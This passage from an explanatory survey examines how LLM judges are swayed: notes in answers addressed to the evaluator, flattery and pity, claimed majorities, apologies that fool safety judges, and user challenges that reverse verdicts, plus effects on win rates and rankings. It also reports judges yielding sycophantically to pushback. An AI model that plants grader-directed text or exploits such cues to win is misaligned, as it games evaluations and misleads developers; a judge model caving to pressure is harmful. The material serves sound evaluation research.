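Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Kev-9B lost 36% of its correct verdicts, slightly more than Kev-4B. Clef and pplx-decider both have 27 billion parameters, but Clef lost almost four times as large a share of its correct verdicts as pplx-decider did. High accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness either. Mercury-Decide is the most accurate of the 14 decision models on LLMBar and the most easily misled by the note. Training remains a possible explanation, but the experiment didn't vary it in a way that would show which part matters.

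Resistance to one kind of text is also weak evidence of resistance to another. Jev lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts to the note but only 0.4% to the plain claim, although both assert that the answer is right. This may be because the note addresses the evaluator, but the texts also differ in wording, and Subramanian tested only one version of each. DReX-Max was unaffected by the note but lost 5.1% to the imitated instruction. Perplexity's decision model, which claimed majorities often misled in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, lost only 4.7% in Subramanian's tests. These results come from a single run with texts that Subramanian wrote for the purpose, so they are better for telling vulnerable judges from resistant ones than for ranking judges within either group.

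Less direct appeals can also sway a judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive language, including flattery, pity and appeals to authority, to otherwise identical maths solutions. These additions raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average. Combining several kinds had a stronger effect, larger models were not much more resistant, and pairwise verdicts were also vulnerable. Text optimised against a particular judge can sway it more than ordinary text.

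### When the note counts against the answer

Claude Haiku 5.5 was more accurate when the wrong answer had the note, picking the right answer in 88.1% of pairs, compared with 74.6% without the note. A judge that ignored the note, as its instructions required, would have scored about the same both times. Subramanian suggests that the judge treated the note as evidence against the answer containing it.

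The published figures give a rough estimate that 17 of every 100 verdicts changed. Haiku initially got about 75 of every 100 pairs right. The note reversed 2.3% of those correct verdicts, or about 2. To end with 88 right, Haiku must also have corrected about 15 of its 25 wrong verdicts. The 2.3% figure alone therefore makes Haiku look much less affected by the note than it was. Chance may account for some of the changes, but not for 15 corrections against only 2 new errors.

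As with false citations, the improvement depends on which answer contained the note. Here it was always the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a note would have scored 100%. The same judge would have been wrong every time if the note had been in the right answer.

Subramanian did not test that placement. Doing so would also help to rule out another explanation, that the note may have led Haiku to examine the answer more carefully. Closer examination should help the judge pick the right answer whichever answer has the note, whereas distrust should make it less likely to pick the right answer when that answer has the note. Distrust seems more likely, since Haiku replied with only a verdict and a probability and had no room to work through the answer again.

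An evaluator might reasonably want to penalise any answer that tries to influence the grading, but that would be a rule about conduct, which the evaluator should state and report separately from correctness. Here the instructions were to ignore such claims, and on JudgeBench the better answer is the correct one. Haiku's verdicts were more often right with the note, but they still depended on it.

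### Challenging the judge after its verdict

Someone can also address the judge after it has decided, by disputing the verdict. This can't happen in most evaluations, because they end with the verdict. It could happen if people were able to appeal an automated moderation decision, an example from *Jagged Judges*.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested such challenges on 100 prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another benchmark of open-ended requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared two answers to every prompt, for a total of 200 decisions. When nobody disputed the decisions, repeating the prompt changed 2 of the 200, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then challenged the decisions by expressing doubt, claiming that outside experts disagreed, or giving an argument for one of the answers.

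In the main test, the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their decisions, and 74% when the challenge cited experts. In a counterbalanced test, the researchers chose which answer to favour regardless of the judge's first decision. The judges changed 19.4% of their decisions, and 31.7% when the challenge cited experts, with no net shift towards the answer the challenge favoured.

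The design of the tests explains part of the difference. In the main test, the challenge always opposes the judge's decision, so a judge that follows it always reverses that decision. In the counterbalanced test, the challenge supports the judge's decision about half the time, and a judge that follows it then keeps the decision. If this were the only difference between the tests, about 24 in 100 decisions would have changed in the counterbalanced test, all towards the answer named in the challenge.

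The changes went in both directions. The judges chose the named answer 49.4% of the time after the challenge, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. Since 19.4% of decisions changed, about 9 in 100 moved to the named answer and 10 or 11 moved away from it. The judges were therefore about as likely to abandon a decision the challenge supported as one it opposed.

This doesn't fit easily with the main test. By the same arithmetic, challenges that opposed the decision reversed only about 18% in the counterbalanced test, compared with 49% in the main test. The two tests probably differed in something besides the choice of answer, perhaps the wording of the challenges. Dutta and Moharir conclude that a challenge can unsettle these judges' decisions but can't reliably steer them to a chosen answer. The counterbalanced test supports that conclusion, but a reader who saw only the 49% could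 easily think that anyone who disputes a verdict can control it.

In the main test, 64% of the reversals on the 86 pairs with human labels moved away from the human preference. Across all the challenges, the judges abandoned 54% of their wrong decisions and 45% of their right ones, but about two thirds of their decisions were right to begin with, so most of the reversals were of right decisions. The challenge that cited experts reduced agreement with people from 67% to 48%. In the counterbalanced test, it reduced agreement only from 63.7% to 60.5%, and the other challenges did not reduce it.

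The judges' confidence scores gave little indication of this instability, as they were at least 70 out of 100 in every decision. After a reversal, the new explanation had little in common with the old one, which suggests that the judge was justifying its new choice rather than correcting a specific mistake.

The reversals also changed rankings. Dutta and Moharir ranked the systems before and after the challenges and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that depends on how many pairs of systems swap order. In the main test, τ was 0.50, so about 7 of the 28 pairs among the eight entries swapped order. Six entries changed position, but the top one stayed first. Two of the eight were collective labels for answers of unknown origin, and the ranking of the six named systems changed less. In the counterbalanced test, the order of those six stayed the same when the researchers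 pooled all the challenges (τ = 1.00), but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.00, so a large change is still possible.

The conversational setting may be partly responsible for the reversals. Language models tend to agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a conflicting answer from another model, with its reasoning. When the conflicting answer came as a reply from a user, the models adopted it 56.1% of the time on average. When they saw it next to their own answer and had to judge between the two, they adopted it 43.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges that Dutta and Moharir tested, was an exception. It adopted the conflicting answer less often when it came from a user (37.6%) than in the side-by-side comparison (46.1%). A confident assertion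 of the other answer, without reasons, succeeded 84.5% of the time. A judge's resistance to notes inside an answer is therefore weak evidence that it will keep its verdict in a conversation.

Dutta and Moharir used only 100 prompts and two older judges from the same family, so their results are weak evidence about current models. *Jagged Judges* tested nine newer models, though on tasks such as classifying a single text as safe or unsafe rather than comparing two answers. A single scripted challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's, but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Depending on the kind of scripted challenge, 56 to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label. These rates are for deliberately difficult items. On an unfiltered sample from one of the datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

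## Why some verdicts flip and others hold

A cue usually flips some of a judge's verdicts but not all. For example, when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, Jev changed 22% of its verdicts. A simple threshold model accounts for much of this pattern, though it is only an illustration and may not describe how a language model computes its verdict.

### A threshold model

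Let *d* be how much better answer A seems to the judge than answer B. The judge picks A if *d* is positive and B if it is negative. A cue that makes B seem better by *c* changes *d* to *d* − *c*.

Suppose *c* is 0.2. If A leads by 0.5, its lead shrinks to 0.3 and the verdict holds. If A leads by 0.1, B moves ahead by 0.1 and the verdict flips. If B was already ahead, the cue only widens its lead. The verdict therefore flips only when

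0 < *d* < *c*.

A cue that makes B seem worse by the same amount flips the verdict only if B was ahead by less than *c*.

Verdicts on close pairs therefore flip first. A weak cue reverses only the verdicts with the narrowest margins, and a stronger cue also reverses some with wider margins.

The robustness rate also depends on the benchmark. If *d* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a cue worth 0.2 flips the 10% of pairs with *d* between 0 and 0.2, so the rate is 0.90. If the benchmark's answers are more evenly matched, with *d* spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, the same cue flips 25% of pairs for the same judge, so the rate is 0.75.

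Swapping the answers affects more pairs than a cue of the same strength does. If A's lead is *d* without the effect of position, and coming first adds *b* to an answer's lead, then A's lead is *d* + *b* when it comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second. The order therefore decides the verdict whenever *d* lies between −*b* and *b*. When *b* is 0.2, this is true of 20% of the pairs on the first benchmark and 50% on the second.

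The model so far leaves out chance. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. In this model, the stronger answer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the gap in strength. A judge that followed this formula would pick the stronger answer 50% of the time at a gap of 0, 88% at a gap of 2 and 98% at a gap of 4. Two verdicts on the same pair differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives 50%, 21% and 4%. Chance changes should therefore cluster on close pairs too.

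### Flips by confidence and by human ratings

Typed decision models make the idea easy to test, because the probability they return shows the margin of each verdict. Lukassen and colleagues sorted verdicts by the judge's probability on the original prompt. Leaving aside emotional tone and citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Verdicts below 0.7 made up about a quarter of all verdicts but three fifths of the flips.

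The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a flip while holding the others constant. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds, and the slope was similar for all eight models. If a verdict has a 30% chance of flipping, raising confidence by 0.1 lowers that to about 17%, and raising it by 0.2 lowers it to about 9%. Verdicts that were initially right had 1.5 times the odds of flipping as those that were wrong, as the threshold model predicts. Most of the cues either favoured the worse answer or counted against the better one, so they could push only right verdicts across the threshold.

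A cue can also shift a judge's probability without flipping its verdict, and this happened about as often as a flip. For swapped answers, claimed majorities, emotional tone and citations on the worse answer, the median decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Repeating the original prompt moved the probability by only 0.003 on average.

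Lukassen and colleagues cite a similar result for Jev from *JEV-as-a-judge*, another study from 2026. Reversing the order of the answers changed 46% of Jev's verdicts below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

Whether a verdict flips depends partly on how close its probability is to 0.5. A cue that lowers the probability by 0.10 can flip a verdict at 0.58 but not one at 0.95. Most cues in the data have effects of this limited size.

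A stricter test measures the gap between the answers independently of the judge. Brocai and Becker used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and 200 student essays that people had marked from 1 to 6. Six fairly small judges compared pairs of these texts in both orders. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed with the order, for the quarter of pairs that people rated closest and the quarter they rated furthest apart. The "first" columns show how many of all the changed verdicts favoured whichever text came first.

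| Judge | Reading ease: close | Far | First | Essays: close | Far | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28 | 10 | 61 | 26 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 | 4 | 97 | 38 | 16 | 3 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30 | 8 | 89 | 35 | 6 | 2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27 | 3 | 89 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91 | 54 | 100 | 81 | 47 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43 | 4 | 99 | 22 | 5 | 86 |

Every judge changed more verdicts on close pairs than on far pairs, and most changed more than twice as many. Gemma-3-4B favoured the first text so strongly that it changed about half of its verdicts even on pairs that people rated far apart. For the other judges, Brocai and Becker attribute the few changes on far pairs to texts that people rate very differently but the judge treats as similar. In the threshold model, whether a verdict changes depends on the difference that the judge perceives.

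The direction of the bias can change with the task, so *b* is not a fixed property of a judge. Four of the six judges leaned towards the first text when comparing reading ease and towards the second when comparing essays. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share favouring the first text was 97% for reading ease and 3% for essays. The two tasks differ in both the texts and the question the judge answers, and the results don't show which difference reverses the bias.

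Close pairs are hard for people too. In the human test by Feng and colleagues, verdicts differed between the two orders on up to 33% of pairs. Different people judged each order, so this figure includes ordinary differences of opinion.

The benchmark also affects how often a judge changes its verdict when it receives an identical prompt twice. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9% of its verdicts on pairs from preference datasets, but under 1% on pairs with a definite answer, where one response is usually clearly better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports high flip rates on pairs that were deliberately chosen to be evenly matched. Both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, and the paper warns that pairs with an obvious difference would have made the judges look artificially consistent. Two robustness rates are therefore hard to compare unless the benchmarks contain similar shares of close pairs.

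### Cues that flip confident verdicts

Tone and citations on the better answer are the exceptions, since they flipped even confident verdicts. An emotional tone flipped about half of the verdicts that a decision model gave with a probability above 0.9, and a citation flipped 14% of them.

In the threshold model, a strong enough cue would flip even a confident verdict. A sad tone on the better answer lowered that answer's probability by 0.56 for the median decision model, enough to take it from 0.95 to 0.39. The flips caused by citations are harder to explain, because citations on the better answer lowered its probability by only 0.17, which would take it from 0.95 to 0.78. Since some of these verdicts flipped anyway, a citation must lower the probability far more for some answers than for others.

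The threshold model therefore needs a separate *c* for each pair of answers. This makes it more realistic but less useful for prediction, because nobody knows *c* for a pair until they have tried the cue on it.

### The same prompts flip different judges

If the pair and the cue matter this much, different judges should tend to flip on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues compared each typed decision model with each LLM judge from 2026. When one of the two flipped on a prompt, the other also flipped 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first kept its verdict. Flips overlapped about as much between two decision models as between a decision model and an LLM judge.

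A second regression measures this overlap. It estimates how easily each prompt flips decision models and, separately, how easily it flips LLM judges, after allowing for each judge's own flip rate in each test. The two estimates correlate at 0.95. The prompt accounts for 38% of the remaining variation in flips among decision models and 42% among LLM judges.

A correlation of 0.95 means that a prompt that is risky for one kind of judge is usually risky for the other. Whether a particular judge flips still depends on that judge and on chance, so the other judge kept its verdict in 73% of the cases where the first one flipped. The correlation estimate is also imprecise. In four of the eleven separate tests, the fitted correlation hit its upper limit of 1.

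Judges may flip on the same pairs because a pair that is close for one judge is close for the others, or because some cue texts are stronger. Emotional rewrites that shifted one decision model's probabilities a lot tended to shift the others' too, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 between models. This suggests that the texts themselves are largely responsible for the flips those rewrites share. The correlation was only 0.17 for swapped answers and 0.11 for the remark about food, so shared flips there are more likely due to close pairs.

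A shared origin may also contribute, since five of the eight decision models come from the Qwen family. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the LLM judges of 2026 come from several companies and overlap at least as much.

### Predicting which verdicts to distrust

If close calls show up in the judges' probabilities, an evaluator should be able to find unreliable verdicts without labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents a method for this called Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR). It rates each majority verdict of a panel of judges rather than a single judge's verdict.

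SCUR fits a model that resembles the threshold model. It treats the log-odds that a judge gives to answer A as the sum of four terms: the panel's shared preference on the item, scaled by how strongly the judge follows it; the judge's own leaning; the effect of a changed condition, such as swapped answers; and noise. To predict a judge's probability on a new item, SCUR uses only the other judges' responses to that item.

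The method then calculates three warning signs. The first, *u*, is high when the predicted preference is close to an even split. The second, *m*, is high when judges are unsure or their probabilities don't match the predictions from the rest of the panel. The third, *s*, is high when changed conditions would move the preference a long way. Each is a percentile relative to a set of unlabelled items, and together they give

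risk = 1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)]^(1/3).

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, for example, give a risk of 0.79.

On Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict was wrong in 34% of all cases but in only 20% of the half that SCUR rated safest. Ranking verdicts by the uncertainty of the panel's average probability instead gave a safest half with a 23% error rate. Averaged over five benchmarks, the error rate was about 27% for all verdicts, 17.4% for the safest half by this simpler ranking and 14.7% for the safest half by SCUR. Most of the gain comes from identifying close calls, and SCUR's more elaborate method lowers the error rate by another 2.7 points. Two of the five benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are much less certain.

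SCUR estimates whether a verdict is wrong, not whether it would flip. It also assumes that a changed condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every item. Ba and colleagues tested swapped answers and changes to the grading rules, but not cues inside an answer, for which the citation results suggest this would be a poor assumption. They warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict if the judges share a bias, which is a practical concern given the overlap between judges.

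### Reading the answers side by side

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges favored features such as length and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two answers directly than when they assessed each one separately.

The proposed remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. *The Comparative Trap* (2024), the paper's preprint, reports accuracies on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive.

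| Judge | Direct comparison | With step-by-step reasoning | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.0 | 32.9 | 41.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.8 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4 | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 50.5 | 70.8 |

Three of the four judges chose the worse answer more than half the time in a direct comparison, so they did worse than guessing. PRePair helped all four. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped less and made Llama-3.1-8B worse, so PRePair's benefit doesn't come just from writing more before the verdict. Analysing the answers separately seems to matter. However, all four judges are old, and with PRePair two still did worse than guessing.

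Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between formats in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Adding distracting features to answers flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. In the threshold model, a direct comparison has to pick a winner even when the answers are nearly equal, so a small cue can decide the result. The same cue may not change a score on a coarse scale, though such a score may also hide a small but real difference in quality.

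Splitting a judgment into parts can make a judge less confident, which can cancel out the gain in stability. Lukassen and colleagues asked decision models a separate question for each of six criteria and averaged the answers. At the same confidence, this lowered the odds of a flip by 21%. But average confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.84, so there were more close calls. Overall, 11.3% of verdicts flipped, compared with 10.9% when the models answered a single question.

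### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, may also change how strongly a judge reacts to a cue. This may be one reason Perplexity Decider and Clef followed claimed majorities far more often than their base model, Qwen3.8-27B.

The correction for chance accounts for part of the gap. Without it, Qwen's figure rises from 6 changed verdicts per 100 to 15, while the two decision models stay at 26 and 27 because they never changed a verdict when a comparison was repeated. Chance has less effect on how far the verdicts moved towards the answer with the claimed majority. That answer's share rose by 9 percentage points for Qwen, 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, so a large difference remains.

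Clef changed 27% of its verdicts in one layout, but only 7% when the claim had its own field and 4% when it also judged the six criteria separately. Perplexity Decider still changed about 20% in both of those last two layouts. Most of the effect on Clef therefore depends on how the request presents the claim, which isn't true of Perplexity Decider. Not every decision model from the Qwen family reacts strongly, since Tev1 changed only 4% of its verdicts in the layout where Clef changed 27%.

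It is unclear how much fine-tuning contributes. Subramanian's test of Kev-4B put the base model behind the same interface to compare calibration. Running Qwen the same way with the majority claims would show how much the additional training matters, and asking Qwen for only a verdict would test the effect of writing an explanation. It would still be hard to identify which training examples make a model follow a claimed majority, because the companies have not published their training data.

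## What flips do to win rates, rankings and training

A developer who compares two systems on 1,000 questions rarely reads all 1,000 verdicts. They look at the win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins. With more than two systems, they look at a ranking built from the comparisons. The ranking influences which model they release, and the verdicts may also decide which answers become training data. The damage from flips depends less on how many there are than on whether they favour one side.

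### Random flips and one-sided flips

Suppose system X deserves to win 60 of 100 comparisons with system Y, and chance flips 10% of all verdicts. X loses 6 of its 60 wins and gains 4 of its 40 losses, so it ends up with 58. If *w* is the true win rate and *f* is the share of verdicts that flip, the measured win rate is

*w*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *w*)*f* = 0.5 + (1 − 2*f*)(*w* − 0.5).

Random flips therefore shrink X's lead over an even split, here from 10 points to 8, but they can't turn it into a deficit unless more than half of all verdicts flip. Detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about (10/8)² ≈ 1.56 times as many comparisons.

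One-sided flips are worse because they can put the weaker system ahead. Suppose X should win only 48 of 100 comparisons, but its answers contain a cue that the judge rewards, and the cue turns 10% of X's losses into wins. That adds 5.2 wins from its 52 losses and raises its measured win rate to 53.2%.

More comparisons only make the wrong result look more certain. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval around 53.2% runs from 50.1% to 56.3%. With 10,000, it runs from 52.2% to 54.2%, still far from the true value of 48%.

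It can take very few one-sided flips to change the leader. If the cue turns a share *g* of X's losses into wins, X takes the lead when

*g* > (0.5 − *w*) / (1 − *w*).

A system with a true win rate of 48% reaches 50% if just under 4% of its losses flip to wins. For a system with a true win rate of 40%, about 17% of its losses would have to flip. Close contests are the most vulnerable to flips, and they are also where a developer most needs the judge.

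The cue must also be more common in one system's answers than in the other's. If both systems pad their answers equally often, the flips in favour of X and those in favour of Y roughly cancel, and the win rate barely moves even if many verdicts change. To predict the error in a win rate, the evaluator therefore needs to know how often each system's answers contain the cue, as well as the judge's robustness rate.

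Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured the effect on win rates directly by adding a cue to all of one model's answers. They did this for each of the two models in turn and averaged the two changes in win rate. The table shows the lowest and highest change among their eleven judges, in percentage points.

| Change to one model's answers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −8 | +15 |
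| Invented source | −8 | 0 |
| Longer paraphrase | −2 | 0 |
| Closing offer of further help | −1 | +2 |
| Shown first instead of second | −29 | +18 |

The apology matters in practice because the judges were deciding which answer was safer. The added sentence declined the request, but the rest of the answer fulfilled it. In one example, the answer apologised, said it could not respond, and then supplied the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, a model that deserved to win 40% of comparisons could have won about 55% by adding the apology, without becoming any safer.

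The direction of the effect also depended on the judge. With Command R as the judge, the model with the apologies dropped by 8 points, so two teams that tested the same pair of models with different judges could have reached opposite conclusions. Position had the largest effect, but it distorts a win rate only if one model's answers appear first more often than the other's. The judges are old, so the sizes of these shifts are weak evidence about current judges.

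### From win rates to a ranking

Evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model to rank whole systems too. Each system *i* has a strength π*ᵢ*, and it beats system *j* with probability

π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most likely, which allows the model to rank even systems that were never compared with each other. If X beats Y in 60% of comparisons, X's strength is 1.5 times Y's. If Y also beats a third system, Z, in 60%, then X's strength is 2.25 times Z's, and the model predicts that X would beat Z in about 69%.

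Evaluators often convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means that one system is ten times as strong as the other. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points. In the example with random flips, X's measured lead shrinks from 70 points to 56. In the example with the rewarded cue, X goes from 14 points behind to 22 points ahead.

With enough comparisons, a judge can make many errors and still rank systems correctly, as long as it makes the same kinds of errors about every system and doesn't favour particular ones. A system with a higher true win rate then also has a higher measured one.

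*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on investment research, used LLM judges to rank research questions by difficulty rather than to rank systems. Three judges compared pairs of questions from a pool of 4,212, and the researchers combined the three verdicts on each pair into a consensus. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to about 77,000 pairwise judgments.

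On a sample of 20,000 pairs, swapping the two questions changed 11 to 21% of each judge's verdicts and 7% of the consensus verdicts, but it hardly changed the ranking. Fitting the model to the swapped verdicts gave a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the original. This is partly because the judges also stated how clear each difference was, and the fit gave the closest calls less than a third of the weight of a clear one. Most of the flips were among those close calls, as the earlier results on margins would suggest.

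The ranking also depended little on which judge made it. Rankings from each judge's verdicts alone correlated with the consensus ranking at 0.946 to 0.974. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each judge's verdicts are part of the consensus and because the questions differ enormously, which makes them much easier to rank than a handful of similar chatbots. One question asks for the number of employees at US Steel, while another asks for a screen of large biotech companies followed by several calculations on the top result.

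Rankings can also correlate highly and still lead to many different decisions. Zhang and colleagues divided the questions into easy, medium and hard. Each judge's own ranking gave the same label as the panel's consensus for only 82.5 to 87.8% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the fewest verdicts when the order of the questions was swapped, yet its ranking was the furthest from the consensus.

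Stability alone can't show that a ranking measures the right thing, because all three judges could share a bias. For example, each judge saw the list of grading criteria for every question and was told not to treat a long list as a sign of difficulty, but the final scores still had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the list's length. That may be bias, or harder questions may need more criteria. The best outside evidence comes from 27 questions in another benchmark for which expert solving times were available. The median time rose from 20 minutes in the quarter ranked easiest to 60 minutes in the quarter ranked hardest, so the scores track difficulty to some extent.

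Park and colleagues used their four judge models to rank those same four models, each of which had written hand simulations for the same 20 tasks. The table shows each model's Elo rating based on each judge's verdicts.

| System | Judge: Opus 5.5 | Judge: Sonnet 5.5 | Judge: GPT-6 Astra | Judge: GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1102 | 1079 | 1125 | 1157 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1050 | 1084 | 1066 | 1073 |
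| Claude Opus 5.5 | 964 | 955 | 934 | 932 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 883 | 883 | 875 | 838 |

Every judge ranked both GPT models above both Claude models, even though the two judges who agreed least did so on only 67.5% of individual pairs. The rankings differed only in that Claude Sonnet 5.5 put GPT-6.1 Sol first, by 5 points, which corresponds to a win rate below 51%.

Each judge also tended to rate models from its own family higher, by up to about 50 points. This preference was too small to reverse the order of the two families, because the smallest gap between them was 86 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge. It would have been enough to reverse the order of two systems 30 points apart. In the full set of 80 tasks, Astra led Sol by only 14 points, and each rating had a margin of error of about 40 points. The data therefore support the order of the families but not that of the top two.

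In the same paper, a program rather than a judge tested whether each simulation met hidden conditions, for example that a lid ended up off the pot. Astra solved 73.8% of the 80 tasks, Sol 63.8%, Opus 61.3% and Sonnet 51.3%, which is the same order as their ratings. The two measures disagreed on tasks with cloth, rope and similar materials, where Opus solved the most but had a lower rating than either GPT model.

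Pooling verdicts from several judges doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a constructed example. One answer to a coding question is correct but terse, and the other is polished but has a fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise prefers the correct answer with probability 0.62, while two general judges each prefer it with probability 0.15. The average is 0.31, so the pooled ranking puts the broken answer first, and collecting more comparisons from the same three judges only increases confidence in that order.

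Yu and colleagues propose a model that estimates a consensus ranking and how each judge systematically departs from it. In the example, the consensus still favours the broken answer. The model makes the expert's disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide which judge is right.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs in each direction, arithmetic can remove the average effect of the errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let θ be the share of comparisons that people would award to system X, and let *p* be the share that the judge awards to X. Let *q*₁ be the share of X's true wins that the judge records as wins, and *q*₀ the share of its true losses that the judge records as losses. Then

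*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

To estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, people label a calibration sample, a smaller set of comparisons that the judge also evaluates. The formula requires *q*₀ + *q*₁ > 1, which means the judge must do better than guessing.

The formula recovers the true values in both earlier examples. For the random flips, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both 0.9, so it gives (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.60. For the rewarded cue, the judge records every true win correctly but only 90% of the losses, so it gives (0.532 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.48.

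Lee and colleagues mostly use a judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7. If this judge awards X 58.8% of the comparisons, the corrected win rate is

(0.588 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.288 / 0.6 = 0.48.

What looked like a clear lead is a slight deficit.

The correction makes the result much less certain, because *q*₀ and *q*₁ are also estimates. Suppose the judge compared 1,000 pairs, and the calibration sample contains 100 true wins and 100 true losses. The ordinary 95% interval for the raw win rate runs from 56 to 62% and excludes the true value. The interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from 37 to 58%. It includes the true value, but it also includes 50%, so it doesn't show which system is better. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the interval would only narrow to about 38 to 57%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

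Without a judge, human labels on 200 comparisons chosen at random from the test would have given a narrower interval, from about 41 to 55%. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If the two systems are evenly matched and the number of verdicts is unlimited, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses must be right more than about 85% of the time. The requirement is higher if one system is clearly stronger.

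None of the seven judges they tested met the requirement on votes from Chatbot Arena, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier. Subramanian tested current judges on MT-Bench's human votes. Their accuracies were mostly between 80 and 86%, which is near the threshold.

The correction removed most of the error when Lee and colleagues tried it on Chatbot Arena. They estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, using a random 10% of the labelled pairs for calibration and the other 90% for testing. Over 100 random splits, the average error moved towards zero for all six models. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time.

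### When the calibration sample lacks the cue

Random splits guarantee that the calibration sample resembles the test data. That guarantee no longer holds when a developer calibrates a judge once and then uses it on new systems. Lee and colleagues show that their correction, unlike several others, still works if the new system differs from those in the calibration sample only in how often it wins. But their correction assumes that *q*₀ and *q*₁ stay the same, and a new cue changes them.

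Suppose a judge has a *q*₀ and *q*₁ of 0.9 on a calibration sample without the cue. A new system deserves to win 48% of its comparisons. Without the cue, the judge would award it 48.4%, and the correction would return 48%. Now suppose that its answers contain a cue that turns 10% of the remaining losses into wins. The judge awards it 53.6%, and the corrected win rate is

(0.536 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 ≈ 0.545.

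The correction has made the error larger, because dividing by 0.8 to undo the shrinkage from random flips also enlarges the part of the win rate that comes from the cue.

If people had labelled some of the new system's own comparisons, they would have found that *q*₁ was now 0.91 and *q*₀ only 0.81. With these values, the formula returns 48% again. Lee and colleagues also discuss letting the error rates depend on features such as length or style, which can work only for features the evaluator has thought of and measured.

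The assumption can also fail without a cue, because judges err more often on close pairs. A calibration sample that mixes strong and weak systems will therefore make a judge look more accurate than it is when it compares two systems of similar quality.

### Choosing answers with a judge

Besides measuring answers, a judge can select them by picking the best of several for a user or a training set. Correcting the average win rate doesn't fix errors in these choices, because each choice depends on individual verdicts.

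Selection can make a rare cue common. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a cue that the judge rewards, and the judge picks the best of sixteen. The chance that at least one of the sixteen contains the cue is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

If 5% of the generated answers contain the cue and the judge always prefers an answer that has it, 56% of the answers it selects from sets of 16 will contain the cue. The share would be about 10% with sets of two and 96% with sets of 64. Generating more answers gives the judge more chances to find a good one, but also makes its bias more likely to determine the choice.

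A weaker preference has a smaller effect. If the cue makes an answer three times as likely to be chosen as one without it, about 12% of the selected answers contain the cue. The selected answers may then become training data for the next version of the model. If that version uses the cue in 12% of its answers, another round of the same selection raises the share to about 28%. The example assumes that the model copies the frequency exactly and that the cue is unrelated to quality, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than forecasting a result.

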